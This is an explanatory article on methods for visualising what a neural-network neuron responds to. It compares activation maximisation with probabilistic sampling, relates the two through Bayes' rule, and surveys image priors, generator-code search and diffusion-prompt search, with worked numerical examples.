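# Probabilistic and optimisation-based methods for visualising what a neuron responds to

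## What it means to visualise a neuron

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through many small calculations called neurons. Training on examples determines each neuron's settings, so no engineer decided what it should respond to. One way to find out is to look at an input that makes the neuron respond. In a network that works on images, that input is an image a person can look at, and this kind of explanation is called visualisation.

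The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) opens with Hubel and Wiesel, who in the 1950s showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. An artificial neuron is easier to study because the experimenter knows every connection, can try any number of inputs, and can calculate an image that activates the neuron instead of having to find one by chance.

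Optimisation methods visualise a neuron by searching for the input that activates it most strongly. Probabilistic methods start with a model of which inputs are common and infer which of them are likely when the neuron is active. The two approaches can produce different pictures of the same neuron, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

### Neurons, activations and layers

A neuron takes in several numbers and outputs one, called its activation. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its weights for them are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives 0.666. The neuron then applies an activation function, here the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron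 in the example has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. The same inputs give a negative sum, so its activation is zero.

Neurons come in layers. The first layer reads the input itself, for example the brightness of each pixel, and every later layer reads the activations of earlier ones. The layers between the input and the final output are hidden layers. Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2016), in *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks*, write a hidden layer as a single formula:

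h(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of incoming numbers, W is a table of weights with one row for each neuron, b holds one constant (a bias) for each neuron, and σ is the activation function. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, one set of weights slides across the image and yields a map of activations instead of a single number. Some researchers use "neuron" to mean the sliding set of weights, and others use it to mean one position on the map.

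A first-layer neuron is easy to picture because it has one weight for each pixel, so its weights can be displayed as an image. Before the activation function, the neuron computes w·x + b, the weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias. Scaling up an input with a positive weighted sum raises this value without limit, so there is a strongest input only if the input's size is capped. If all the inputs being compared have the same length ρ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), then w·x equals ρ times the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and x, which is largest when x points in the same direction as w. As Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, the strongest input is therefore a scaled copy of the weights. For the first of Feucht and Bau's neurons, the strongest input of length 1 is about (0.32,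 −0.02, 0.95), which is almost entirely the third number. Weight images often look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits, and like edges in networks trained on patches of natural images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the inputs an optimiser finds for first-layer neurons look nearly the same as the neurons' own weights.

None of this carries over to a deeper neuron, whose weights apply to the previous layer's activations rather than to pixels. One can still draw these weights, but *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the resulting patterns as hard to understand. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) attributes researchers' earlier focus on the first layer to the lack of a projection from deeper layers back to pixels.

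Multiplying the weights of successive layers together shows which pixels a deeper neuron responds to only if the layers are linear, and the activation function between them makes them nonlinear. Suppose two first-layer neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) from two inputs, and a second-layer neuron adds their activations. The second-layer neuron responds whenever the inputs differ, whichever is larger, but multiplying the weights gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), which is a blank image. No single image could fully show what this neuron responds to, because it has two strongest inputs of any given length, each the negative of the other. More generally, the change to the input that would raise a deeper neuron's activation depends on the current input, whereas for a first-layer neuron that change is always in the direction of its weights.

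### The strongest input and the most likely one

For a deeper neuron, then, the picture has to come from something other than the weights. One candidate is the input that activates the neuron most, within the limits of the search. Activation maximisation is the search for this input, usually by making many small adjustments to the pixels. The input need not be one the network will ever encounter.

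The other candidate is the most likely activating input. To define it one needs a prior, a probability distribution p(x) over inputs that records how common each is before anyone considers the neuron. One also needs conditional probability: p(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases where B holds. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x | active) = p(active | x) × p(x) / p(active)

Bayes' rule gives p(x | active) = p(active | x) p(x) / p(active), where p(x | active) is the probability of input x given that the neuron is active. The neuron determines p(active | x), which is 1 or 0 for a neuron that either fires or does not. The prior, p(x), comes from the world or a model of it. The divisor, p(active), is how often the neuron is active overall. It is the same for every x, so it rescales all the candidates without changing which is most probable. Nguyen and colleagues write the same product as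 p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where y stands for the neuron, and treat it as a model of images multiplied by a classifier.

A neuron with three inputs is enough to show how the two candidates differ. Each input is either on (1) or off (0) and has weight 1, and the neuron fires when at least two are on. The inputs are independent and are on with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so the probability of (1,1,0) is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432.

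| Input | Sum | Probability | Probability given that the neuron fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 3 | 0.108 | 0.17 |
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 0.432 | 0.69 |
| (1,0,1) | 2 | 0.072 | 0.12 |
| (0,1,1) | 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| the other four | 0 or 1 | 0.376 | 0 |

The neuron fires with probability 0.624, the total of the first four rows, and dividing each of those rows by 0.624 gives the last column. The largest sum is at (1,1,1), which turns up about one time in nine. The most likely firing input is (1,1,0), with probability 0.432 overall and 0.69 given that the neuron fires. (The firing itself is all or nothing, so it cannot rank the four inputs. The ranking by strength has to use the sum before the threshold, which is also the quantity that Erhan and colleagues maximise.)

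The neuron treats its three inputs identically. The strongest input, (1,1,1), reflects this, but the most likely firing input, (1,1,0), has the third input off only because it is usually off. If the third input's probability of being on rose from 0.2 to 0.7, the most likely firing input would become (1,1,1), with probability 0.378 compared with 0.162 for (1,1,0), even though the neuron had not changed. At the original probability, however, (1,1,1) is a poor guide to what is usually happening when the neuron fires.

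Erhan and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show that the two candidates coincide when the inputs that occur with an active neuron are concentrated tightly enough around one point, relative to the spread of the prior. The candidates coincide by design in a sum-product network, where every neuron outputs a probability. Vergari and colleagues observe that the input that maximises a neuron in such a network is the most probable input under that neuron's own distribution.

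It is also easy to confuse how often an input is on when the neuron fires with how often the neuron fires when that input is on. A gallery of firing cases is evidence only about the former. The first input is on in 98 per cent of the cases where the neuron fires, so it would appear in nearly every example in such a gallery, yet the neuron fires only 68 per cent of the time when that input is on. The third input is on in just 31 per cent of firings, but the neuron fires 96 per cent of the time when this input is on. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) makes the same distinction for descriptions in words, separating the probability that a concept is present given that the neuron is active from the probability that the neuron is active given the concept.

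### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

A picture of what a neuron responds to can be convincing but wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, gives widely used definitions of plausibility, how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Its example is a system with an extra component, trained on written explanations, that writes a reason for each decision. The reasons may read well, but nothing guarantees that they match how the system decided. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that user studies can measure plausibility but not faithfulness, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can leave users believing in a rationale that the model does not follow.

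Images of neurons carry the same risk. A synthetic picture with natural colours and a recognisable object is more persuasive than a patch of coloured noise, but its natural look may come from the image prior. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior makes it unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior or from the network under study. Any check used to settle this doubt must be able to count against the explanation, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) lists under independence. That paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

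For a single neuron, the standard is fairly concrete because a visualisation has to be faithful to the map from inputs to activations. The neuron's effects on later layers are a separate matter, which Oikarinen and colleagues leave aside. Five criteria from different papers make the standard easier to apply.

1. The explanation predicts activations on new inputs. It should let a person work out which inputs will activate the neuron and also which will not.
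2. It is specific to this neuron. An image that excites many neurons in the layer, or a description broad enough to fit them all, does not pick this one out.
3. It resembles inputs that the network meets. For a classifier of photographs, this means an image that could pass for one of the training images.
4. The network processes it as it processes such inputs. On its way to the neuron, the image should activate much the same other neurons as a natural image would.
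5. It covers the neuron's whole range of activation. Weak and middling responses need explaining as well as the highest.

A search can find an image that strongly excites a neuron but is not specific to it. Nguyen and colleagues mention that an image optimised for the output neuron "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly too, since the two antelopes look alike, so it may not show what is unique to the hartebeest neuron. Erhan and colleagues check for this by feeding the network the pattern they found for one neuron and recording how strongly the other neurons respond.

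The fourth criterion is that a visualisation should take a similar path through the network to natural images. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues for this because visualisations are meant to explain how networks handle natural images. If a neuron responds to cats, a good visualisation should also activate the neurons for paws and other cat features that photographs of cats activate. This is stricter than requiring resemblance, because an image might look right to a person and still activate the neuron through an unusual path.

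Both kinds of method have difficulty covering a neuron's whole range of activations when they produce only one image. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) acknowledges that looking only at the highest activations removes complexity and keeps the analysis manageable, but argues for examining other levels as well. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) notes that the five or ten images that activate a neuron most do not fully show its function. One remedy is to divide the range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) sorts a neuron's activations into clusters and explains each cluster separately. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) instead links each concept to a band around the average activation it produces, with a width that depends on how much the activation varies.

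The three-input neuron illustrates how much a single image leaves out. If a viewer takes the image (1,1,1) for the whole rule and predicts firing only when all three inputs are on, the neuron will fire unexpectedly on 51.6 per cent of inputs. For a viewer who predicts firing only on (1,1,0), the figure is 19.2 per cent, but this advantage depends on the prior. If the first and third inputs exchange probabilities, the error rate for (1,1,0) rises to 61.2 per cent, while the rate for (1,1,1) stays the same. Neither image shows the rule "at least two of the three", which makes no errors under either set of probabilities.

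## Searching for the strongest input and sampling likely ones, 2006 to 2009

Both approaches had forerunners in 2006. In *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) calculated the inputs that most strongly excited simulated neurons in a model of the visual cortex. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained a network to generate images of handwritten digits, and chose which digit it generated by holding one neuron on. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues at the Université de Montréal applied a search method and a sampling method to the same neurons and showed the resulting images side by side.

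The neurons that Berkes and Wiskott studied add up weighted pixels, as a first-layer neuron does, but also add weighted products of pairs of pixels. For such a neuron, the strongest input depends on the input length the search allows. For example, among inputs of length 0.5, the strongest for the neuron g(x) = x₁ + x₂² is (0.5, 0), which suggests that only the first pixel matters. Among inputs of length 5, the strongest are (0.5, 4.97) and (0.5, −4.97), and the second pixel dominates both.

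Berkes and Wiskott usually set the length to the average length of the input images so that the result would be representative of typical input. For almost all their neurons, the strongest input was a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges, which agrees with recordings from the primary visual cortex. They warned, however, that if the strongest input lies in a region where real inputs are rare, other inputs may drive the neuron more often and characterise it better. A symptom would be that the strongest input produces an activation far outside the neuron's normal range.

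### Activation maximisation step by step

The simplest way to find an input that excites a neuron is to look through the dataset for one. Erhan and colleagues saw several difficulties with this. Someone has to decide how many images to keep for each neuron and how to work out what they have in common, and often only part of an image is responsible for the high activation, which is hard to judge by eye. There is also no need to stick to images that already exist. They therefore posed the task as an optimisation problem:

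x* = the x that maximises h(x), among all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, before the activation function, ‖x‖ is the length of the input, and ρ is a fixed number. Their procedure for a neuron in the second or third hidden layer went as follows.

1. Start with noise: give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the input. This is a list with one number per pixel, each saying how fast the activation would rise if that pixel alone became slightly brighter.
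3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image. The multiple is called the learning rate.
4. Rescale the image so that its length equals the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation has almost stopped rising.

The gradient comes from the same backward calculation used to train a network, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The two-pixel neuron from the previous section adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the random start is (0.9, 0.2), the activation is 0.7 and only the first ReLU is on, so the gradient is (1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.5, the step leads to (1.4, −0.3), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.98, −0.21), where the activation is 1.19. The next round gives (0.90, −0.43) and an activation of 1.33, and further rounds approach (0.71, −0.71), where the activation is 1.41. A start at (0.2, 0.9) approaches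 (−0.71, 0.71) instead, with the same activation.

The search finds a local maximum that depends on where it starts and may not be the global one. If different starts lead to different results, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. Averaging would be a poor choice for the two-pixel neuron, because its two maxima cancel to give a blank image.

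The method needs only a learning rate and a stopping rule. In their experiments, one learning rate worked for every neuron in a layer. They put no limits on individual pixel values. When they tried to keep the pixels of digit images between 0 and 1, the results got worse, and they argued that a picture meant to resemble a set of weights need not be a valid image. The finished pattern can therefore contain negative pixel values, which do not occur in scans of handwritten digits.

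### A network that can generate images

Sampling requires a network that defines a probability distribution over its own inputs. The deep belief net of Hinton and colleagues is one such network. It is built from restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), each of which has one visible layer and one hidden layer. Every visible neuron is connected to every hidden neuron, with the same weight in both directions, and neurons within a layer are not connected to each other.

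The neurons in an RBM are random. Each is either on (1) or off (0), and the probability that it is on depends on the states of the neurons in the other layer:

p(on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

where a is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias. This S-shaped function is called the sigmoid. A sum of 0 gives an even chance, a sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

Gibbs sampling generates an image from an RBM by starting with random states, then alternating between updating all the hidden neurons given the visible ones and all the visible neurons given the hidden ones. After enough rounds, each combination of states appears with a frequency that matches its probability under the model. Training adjusts the weights so that the visible states generated this way resemble the training data.

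A deep belief net is a stack of RBMs. The first learns from images, and each later one learns from the hidden states of the one below it. In the finished stack, only the top two layers keep their two-way connections, and the layers below them pass signals downwards when the network generates an image. The digit network of Hinton and colleagues had 784 pixels, hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, and ten label neurons, one for each digit. The label neurons and the upper layer of 500 both had two-way connections to the top layer. To generate a particular digit, Hinton and colleagues fixed its label neuron at 1, ran Gibbs sampling in the top layers and made a single pass down to the pixels.

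They ran 1,000 rounds of Gibbs sampling between displayed images. The number matters because consecutive states resemble each other, and a chain that has not run for long may still show traces of its starting point. *Explanation of the digit movies*, a web page about the same network, mentions that 300 rounds from a random start are not quite enough for the network to always reach states that suit the label.

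### Sampling with one neuron held on

Erhan and colleagues adapted this procedure by clamping a hidden neuron instead of a label. To study a neuron in layer j, they discard every layer above it, so that layer j and the one below form the top pair. They hold the chosen neuron at 1, while every other neuron in the two layers starts in a random state and is free to change. Gibbs sampling then alternates between the two layers. Every 100 rounds, they pass the lower layer's current state down through the rest of the network, one layer at a time, to produce an image.

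The images are samples from p(x | active), the distribution of inputs given that the neuron is on, as the network models it. One can display a row of them or summarise them by their mean, E[x | active]. The number of samples is essentially the only setting to tune. The method depends on the chain moving freely among all the kinds of image that activate the neuron, and according to the 2009 report, this does not always happen.

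Clamped sampling also requires a generative model, so it cannot be used on the other network in the study, a stacked denoising auto-encoder, which learns by restoring images whose pixels have been randomly corrupted. Activation maximisation works on both networks because it needs only a gradient.

### Adding up the weights of lower layers

The 2009 comparison included an older method that represents a second-layer neuron as a weighted sum of the first layer's weight images, in practice using only the strongest connections. It requires neither search nor sampling. In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Ekanadham, Ng and Lee reported second-layer neurons that responded to contours, corners and junctions, and Erhan and colleagues wanted to know whether other methods would produce patterns similar to those this technique had shown. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable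 Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* extended the technique to the third layer by adding together second-layer images.

The method is fast, but it gives a blank image for the two-pixel neuron because it skips the activation functions between the layers. It also has no principled way to decide how many connections to include, so Erhan and colleagues chose 100 by eye.

The weighted sum is nevertheless close to what a gradient search uses for its steps. If a second-layer neuron computes v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …, where each s is the sigmoid activation of a first-layer neuron with weight image w, then the gradient with respect to the pixels is

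v₁s₁(1 − s₁)w₁ + v₂s₂(1 − s₂)w₂ + …

Without the factors s(1 − s), this is the weighted sum of the weight images. Each factor is 0.25 when a first-layer neuron's activation is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The two directions are therefore roughly the same as long as few first-layer neurons have activations close to 0 or 1. Neurons that saturate add almost nothing to the gradient, but their weight images are still included in full in the weighted sum.

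### What Bayes' rule says about searching and sampling

In a deep belief net, the probability that a neuron is on rises with its weighted sum, so the input that maximises one also maximises the other. Activation maximisation is thus a search for the x with the highest p(active | x). (This is only approximately true in higher layers, where the exact probability is too costly to compute and the network's upward pass stands in for it.) Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives

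p(active | x) = p(active) × p(x | active) / p(x)

Since p(active) is the same for every input, the search in effect maximises the ratio p(x | active) / p(x), which is the factor by which an input's probability rises when the neuron is active. The most likely activating input maximises only the numerator, p(x | active). The search can therefore return an input that is rare even among activating inputs, provided that it is rarer still among inputs in general.

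Erhan and colleagues first consider an extreme case in which the neuron is on for only one image, x⁺. The mean of the samples is then x⁺, and the search also ends at x⁺ because the ratio is zero for every other image. More generally, they state that the two methods should give very similar results if p(x | active) is concentrated enough around one image compared with p(x).

An example with a single pixel shows how much is enough. Let the pixel follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation s, and let its values when the neuron is on follow a narrower bell curve centred on m with standard deviation t. The samples have mean m, which is also the most likely activating value. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the ratio to zero gives the strongest input:

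x* = m / (1 − t²/s²)

| t/s | Mean of the samples | Strongest input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.26 |

The table takes m = s = 1. The two methods differ by one per cent when the neuron's inputs are a tenth as spread out as inputs in general. When the two spreads are nearly equal, the search ends more than five standard deviations from the centre of the prior, at a value that almost never occurs. As t approaches s, the strongest input moves away without limit unless the input's length is capped. Berkes and Wiskott had warned about this situation.

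Concentration can also fail when a neuron is on for two quite different kinds of image, as the two-pixel neuron is. Each run of the search then finds one kind, while the mean of the samples blends both into an image that may itself be improbable. The mean is the most likely activating input only when the distribution has a single, roughly symmetrical peak. Erhan and colleagues remark that the nonlinearities in a deep network could easily make the concentration assumption untrue. Their search also produces patterns with negative pixels, which the equation does not cover because they have zero probability under a model of digit images.

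The equation also shows how to turn a search into a probabilistic method. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) adds log p(x) to the log activation probability before maximising, which multiplies the ratio by p(x) and leaves p(x | active). Apart from errors in the model of p(x), the search then looks for the most likely input given that the neuron is active. This is the reasoning behind the image priors that researchers added to activation maximisation from 2013 onwards.

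### The comparison on digits and image patches

Erhan and colleagues trained both kinds of network, each with three hidden layers, on two datasets. One had 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending images from MNIST, a standard collection. The other had 100,000 patches of 12×12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. For the digits, they show the networks before any training on labels, because they could not sample from a deep belief net after that training.

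In networks trained on digits, activation maximisation produced third-layer patterns that looked like fragments of digits or like invented digits. In networks trained on natural image patches, it found gratings in the second layer of the deep belief net and corner detectors in the second and third layers of the auto-encoder. The results also showed that judging a network by its first layer can be misleading. On natural patches, the deep belief net's first-layer weights lacked the clean edge-like structure of the auto-encoder's, and someone who looked only at those weights might have rejected the model. Yet its second-layer patterns included edge-like features as well as gratings.

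They ran the search from nine random starts for each neuron and kept the pattern with the highest activation. They call it very surprising that most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, even though the mathematics allows many separate maxima. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these neurons tend to have a single dominant peak.

The nine searches all started in the same broad region of image space. Every pixel began between 0 and 1, so any two starting images had a cosine of about 0.75 between them, an angle of about 41 degrees. Noise centred on zero would have given angles close to 90 degrees. The searches could still have reached different results, and on larger images they did.

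Erhan and colleagues next checked whether each pattern was specific to its neuron. They tabulated the activations with a row for each pattern and a column for each neuron, then scaled the table to remove the effect of neurons that respond to very many patterns. The largest values lay on the diagonal, which pairs each pattern with the neuron it came from, so they judged the patterns to be mostly specific.

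This is the only test in the study that could have counted against a picture regardless of how it looked. But even if the diagonal is strong after the scaling, a pattern could still excite a generally responsive neuron more than the neuron it was made for. The table also covers only patterns made by the search, so it does not show whether the neurons respond to similar features in real digits or photographs.

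Sampling produced different pictures. For natural patches, all the samples for a given neuron showed similar patterns. For digits, each neuron had one or two typical shapes, and the mean of its samples looked like a digit or two superimposed digits. Some neurons may have more typical shapes than this, because the chains ran for only 100 rounds between samples, a tenth as many as Hinton and colleagues had used, and a slow chain can stay near one shape and miss others.

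The direct comparison of the three methods used 36 second-layer neurons from the deep belief net trained on digits and 144 from the one trained on patches. For the digits, the sample means nearly always looked like whole digits. The search gave sharper patterns that looked like parts of images, and the weighted sums seemed to recover only portions of those patterns. Many of the pictures that the three methods produced for a given neuron shared features.

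Clamping explains much of why sampling produces whole digits while the search produces only parts of them. Clamping holds one neuron on but leaves the others in its layer free, and they fill in the rest of a plausible digit. If the clamped neuron detects a particular stroke, the samples will be complete digits that contain the stroke. The search doesn't favour what digits usually contain, because Bayes' rule divides by p(x). Erhan and colleagues suggest that the image parts may represent the neuron itself more accurately, since the samples also reflect all the other neurons.

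That reading is fair if the aim is to know what raises the activation, but the samples show which digits the neuron responds to in practice, which a stroke alone does not. The 2009 report therefore treats the methods as complementary. A search produces a feature, and the viewer has to think of examples that would fit it, whereas sampling provides the examples but the viewer must work out what they share.

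The authors admitted that they had no objective measure of which method was better. They preferred activation maximisation because its results were visually "more interesting", which is a judgement about how the pictures look, not whether they are faithful. They did not run the specificity check on the sample means, but doing so would not have settled the matter, because the check scores pictures by how strongly they activate a neuron and so favours a method that searches for high activation.

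### Larger patches and several peaks

Both methods failed when Erhan and colleagues moved from natural patches of 12×12 pixels to patches of 20×20. The search no longer converged on a single pattern. The samples for a clamped neuron fell into many different groups, and their mean was no longer interpretable. They attributed the failure to the complexity of the input distribution and suspected that the methods had worked earlier only because digits and tiny patches are simple. Photographs vary much more than digits, and a larger patch has room for more of that variety. The number of pixels alone cannot explain the failure, since the digit images had 784 pixels and the larger patches only 400.

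It makes sense that the two methods failed together. If a neuron is active for many dissimilar images, p(x | active) has many peaks and lacks the concentration that makes searching and sampling agree. The authors doubted that a simple picture of a higher-layer neuron would exist for larger images, but hoped that convolutional networks, then new to this kind of unsupervised learning, might still allow good visualisations.

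One response was to show more than a single image. Berkes and Wiskott had already paired each strongest input with its invariances, the changes to the input that affect the neuron's activation least. Erhan's talk *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, on work then in progress, described tools for displaying the whole range of inputs to which an upper-layer neuron is invariant. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a page about neurons in a later convolutional network, cites both lines of work and illustrates how much is gained by showing the invariances as well as the strongest input.

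The basic search also stayed in use. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports that Le and colleagues used it to visualise the object classes that a deep auto-encoder had learned without labels. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) introduces the method in almost the same words used in 2009. The user still has to choose a learning rate and a stopping rule, but the paper's basic formula omits the limit on the input's length.

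## Activation maximisation with assumptions about natural images, from 2013

The 2009 search had failed even on patches of 20×20 pixels. From 2013, researchers made it work on full-sized photographs by adding assumptions about what natural images look like. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 classes. The labels made it easy to choose a neuron, because each output neuron stands for one known class.

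### Why an unconstrained search finds noise

Without assumptions about natural images, the search produces images that activate the neuron strongly but don't help explain what it responds to. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that plain gradient ascent on a class probability quickly produces unrecognisable images with probabilities above 99.99 per cent. In an example from the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the result is fine-grained noise that the network classifies as a bell pepper. A search that starts from a photograph can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks almost the same as the photograph but receives a different label, such as a school bus labelled "ostrich".

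Part of the reason is that an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can together raise the activation a lot without forming a recognisable picture. The network in the bell pepper example takes colour images of 227×227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. If the activation is roughly linear over small changes, and the search moves every number by 0.01 in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by about 1,546 times the average slope. To get the same rise by changing a single number with average slope, the search would have to move it by about 1,546, far outside the range of any photograph.

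These changes look like speckle because the objective doesn't favour similar neighbouring pixels. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies (gradual changes across the image), but a neuron's gradient often has large high-frequency components, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. The search also favours speckle because, by Bayes' rule, it in effect divides by p(x), the probability of the image as a photograph, which is extremely low for speckle.

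### Penalties, blurring and jitter

Most of the remedies subtract a penalty from the activation a(x):

x* = the x that maximises a(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty that measures how unnatural the image is in some respect, and λ sets its weight. Each step of the search now follows the gradient of the activation minus the gradient of the weighted penalty.

Simonyan and colleagues used the squared length, R(x) = ‖x‖², as the penalty. They had centred the training images on zero, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. This penalty discourages extreme pixel values but does little to reduce speckle. For a first-layer neuron, w·x − λ‖x‖² is highest at x = w/(2λ), which is a scaled copy of the weights, as it is when the length of x is fixed. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* applies the same idea by shrinking the pixel values by one per cent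 at each step. It obtains more recognisable images by combining this with a very slight blur after each step and setting the weakest fifth of the pixels to zero.

A smoothness penalty deals with speckle more directly. Total variation, one such penalty, adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The rows (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have the same Euclidean length, but their total variations are 3 and 1, so rapid alternation is penalised more than a clean edge. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) credits the use of total variation in activation maximisation to Mahendran and colleagues, and blurring to Yosinski and colleagues (2015). Blurring needs no formula for R, since the search replaces the image with a slightly blurred copy at each step.

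Jitter, which the same paper credits to Mordvintsev and colleagues (2015), shifts the image randomly by a few pixels before each step. Later versions also rotate and rescale it. The search then maximises the average activation over the altered copies. For a neuron with weights (1, −1, 1, −1), stripes of the form (1, −1, 1, −1) give an activation of 4 before any activation function, but the same stripes shifted by one pixel give −4, so the two average to 0. Broad shapes lose much less activation from such a shift. However, if a neuron really does respond to fine stripes in one exact position, jitter removes them from its picture.

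Zhu and Cangelosi report that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) combined random transformations and total variation with assumptions about frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall), so a search can adjust the waves instead of the pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi do this and attribute the suppression of high-frequency noise to it. But under plain gradient ascent, switching from pixels to waves cannot suppress noise by itself. The switch works like a rotation of the axes, so the search takes the same steps unless it also gives low frequencies larger steps. The random shifts, rotations and rescalings in their procedure may account for much of the noise suppression. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) instead uses Sobolev-type regularisation, which takes into account how sharply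 an image changes from point to point.

Fel and colleagues (2023) went further with Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), which fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and adjusts only the phases, so the search can no longer add high-frequency energy. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the image's length, as in 2009. For a first-layer neuron, the best image combines the phases of the weights with the magnitudes of natural images. If the neuron has no weight at some frequency, the image still contains that frequency at its typical natural-image magnitude, with its starting phase.

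Such penalties mostly correct local properties such as colour and smoothness. In the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, images for the bell pepper neuron show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. The search could also be responsible, because changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add another piece of skin than to compose a whole vegetable.

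The starting image also matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the results of Yosinski and colleagues as heavily dependent on it. The survey, however, reports that different random starting images often lead to similar pictures, as they did in 2009, perhaps because the starting images are much alike. Some researchers start from an average of training images instead, which gives more coherent objects.

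Zhu and Cangelosi ran the same method on four networks. The pictures for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, showed repeated copies of ladybirds and butterflies. Those for a vision transformer, a network that compares patches from all over the image, were diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the contrast to the networks' designs. But according to the survey, different designs often need different search settings to give their best results, so part of the contrast may come from the search.

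### Searching the codes of a generator network

A neural network can learn what photographs look like, so the assumptions don't have to be written by hand. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers, called a code, into an image. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. It was trained to match the original pixels, to produce similar activations in CaffeNet, and to make images that another network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, would classify as real.

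To visualise a neuron, they search for a code y instead of an image:

y* = the y that maximises a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here G(y) is the image the generator makes from the code y. The gradient passes from the neuron back through the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and kept every number in the code between zero and three standard deviations, calculated from the codes of real images. Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, so the search cannot easily produce speckle.

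The resulting images had natural colours and often showed a whole object, but codes taken from CaffeNet's earlier, convolutional layers gave repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in such a code describes only a small region. The search then has to adjust each region without information about whether the whole picture shows one robin or four.

The way they chose settings weakens the pictures as evidence. They tried random combinations of λ, learning rate and number of steps, and kept the ones that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its neuron and how recognisable it was. Choosing plausible images therefore did not guarantee that they faithfully showed what the neuron responds to.

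The same generator worked well on a network of nearly the same design trained to recognise 205 kinds of place. It produced poorer images for GoogLeNet and even poorer ones for ResNet-50, whose designs differ more from CaffeNet's. These networks are also deeper, which may have weakened the gradient. For CaffeNet itself, the generator produced poor images of human and animal faces. A learned prior can leave out features that drive a neuron, as well as add features that do not.

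### Searching the prompts of a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps, usually under the guidance of a written prompt. Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer (Pennisi and colleagues) and DEXTER (Carnemolla and colleagues), search for a prompt whose images activate the neuron. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write their shared objective as

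c* = the c that maximises the average of a(x) over images x drawn with prompt c

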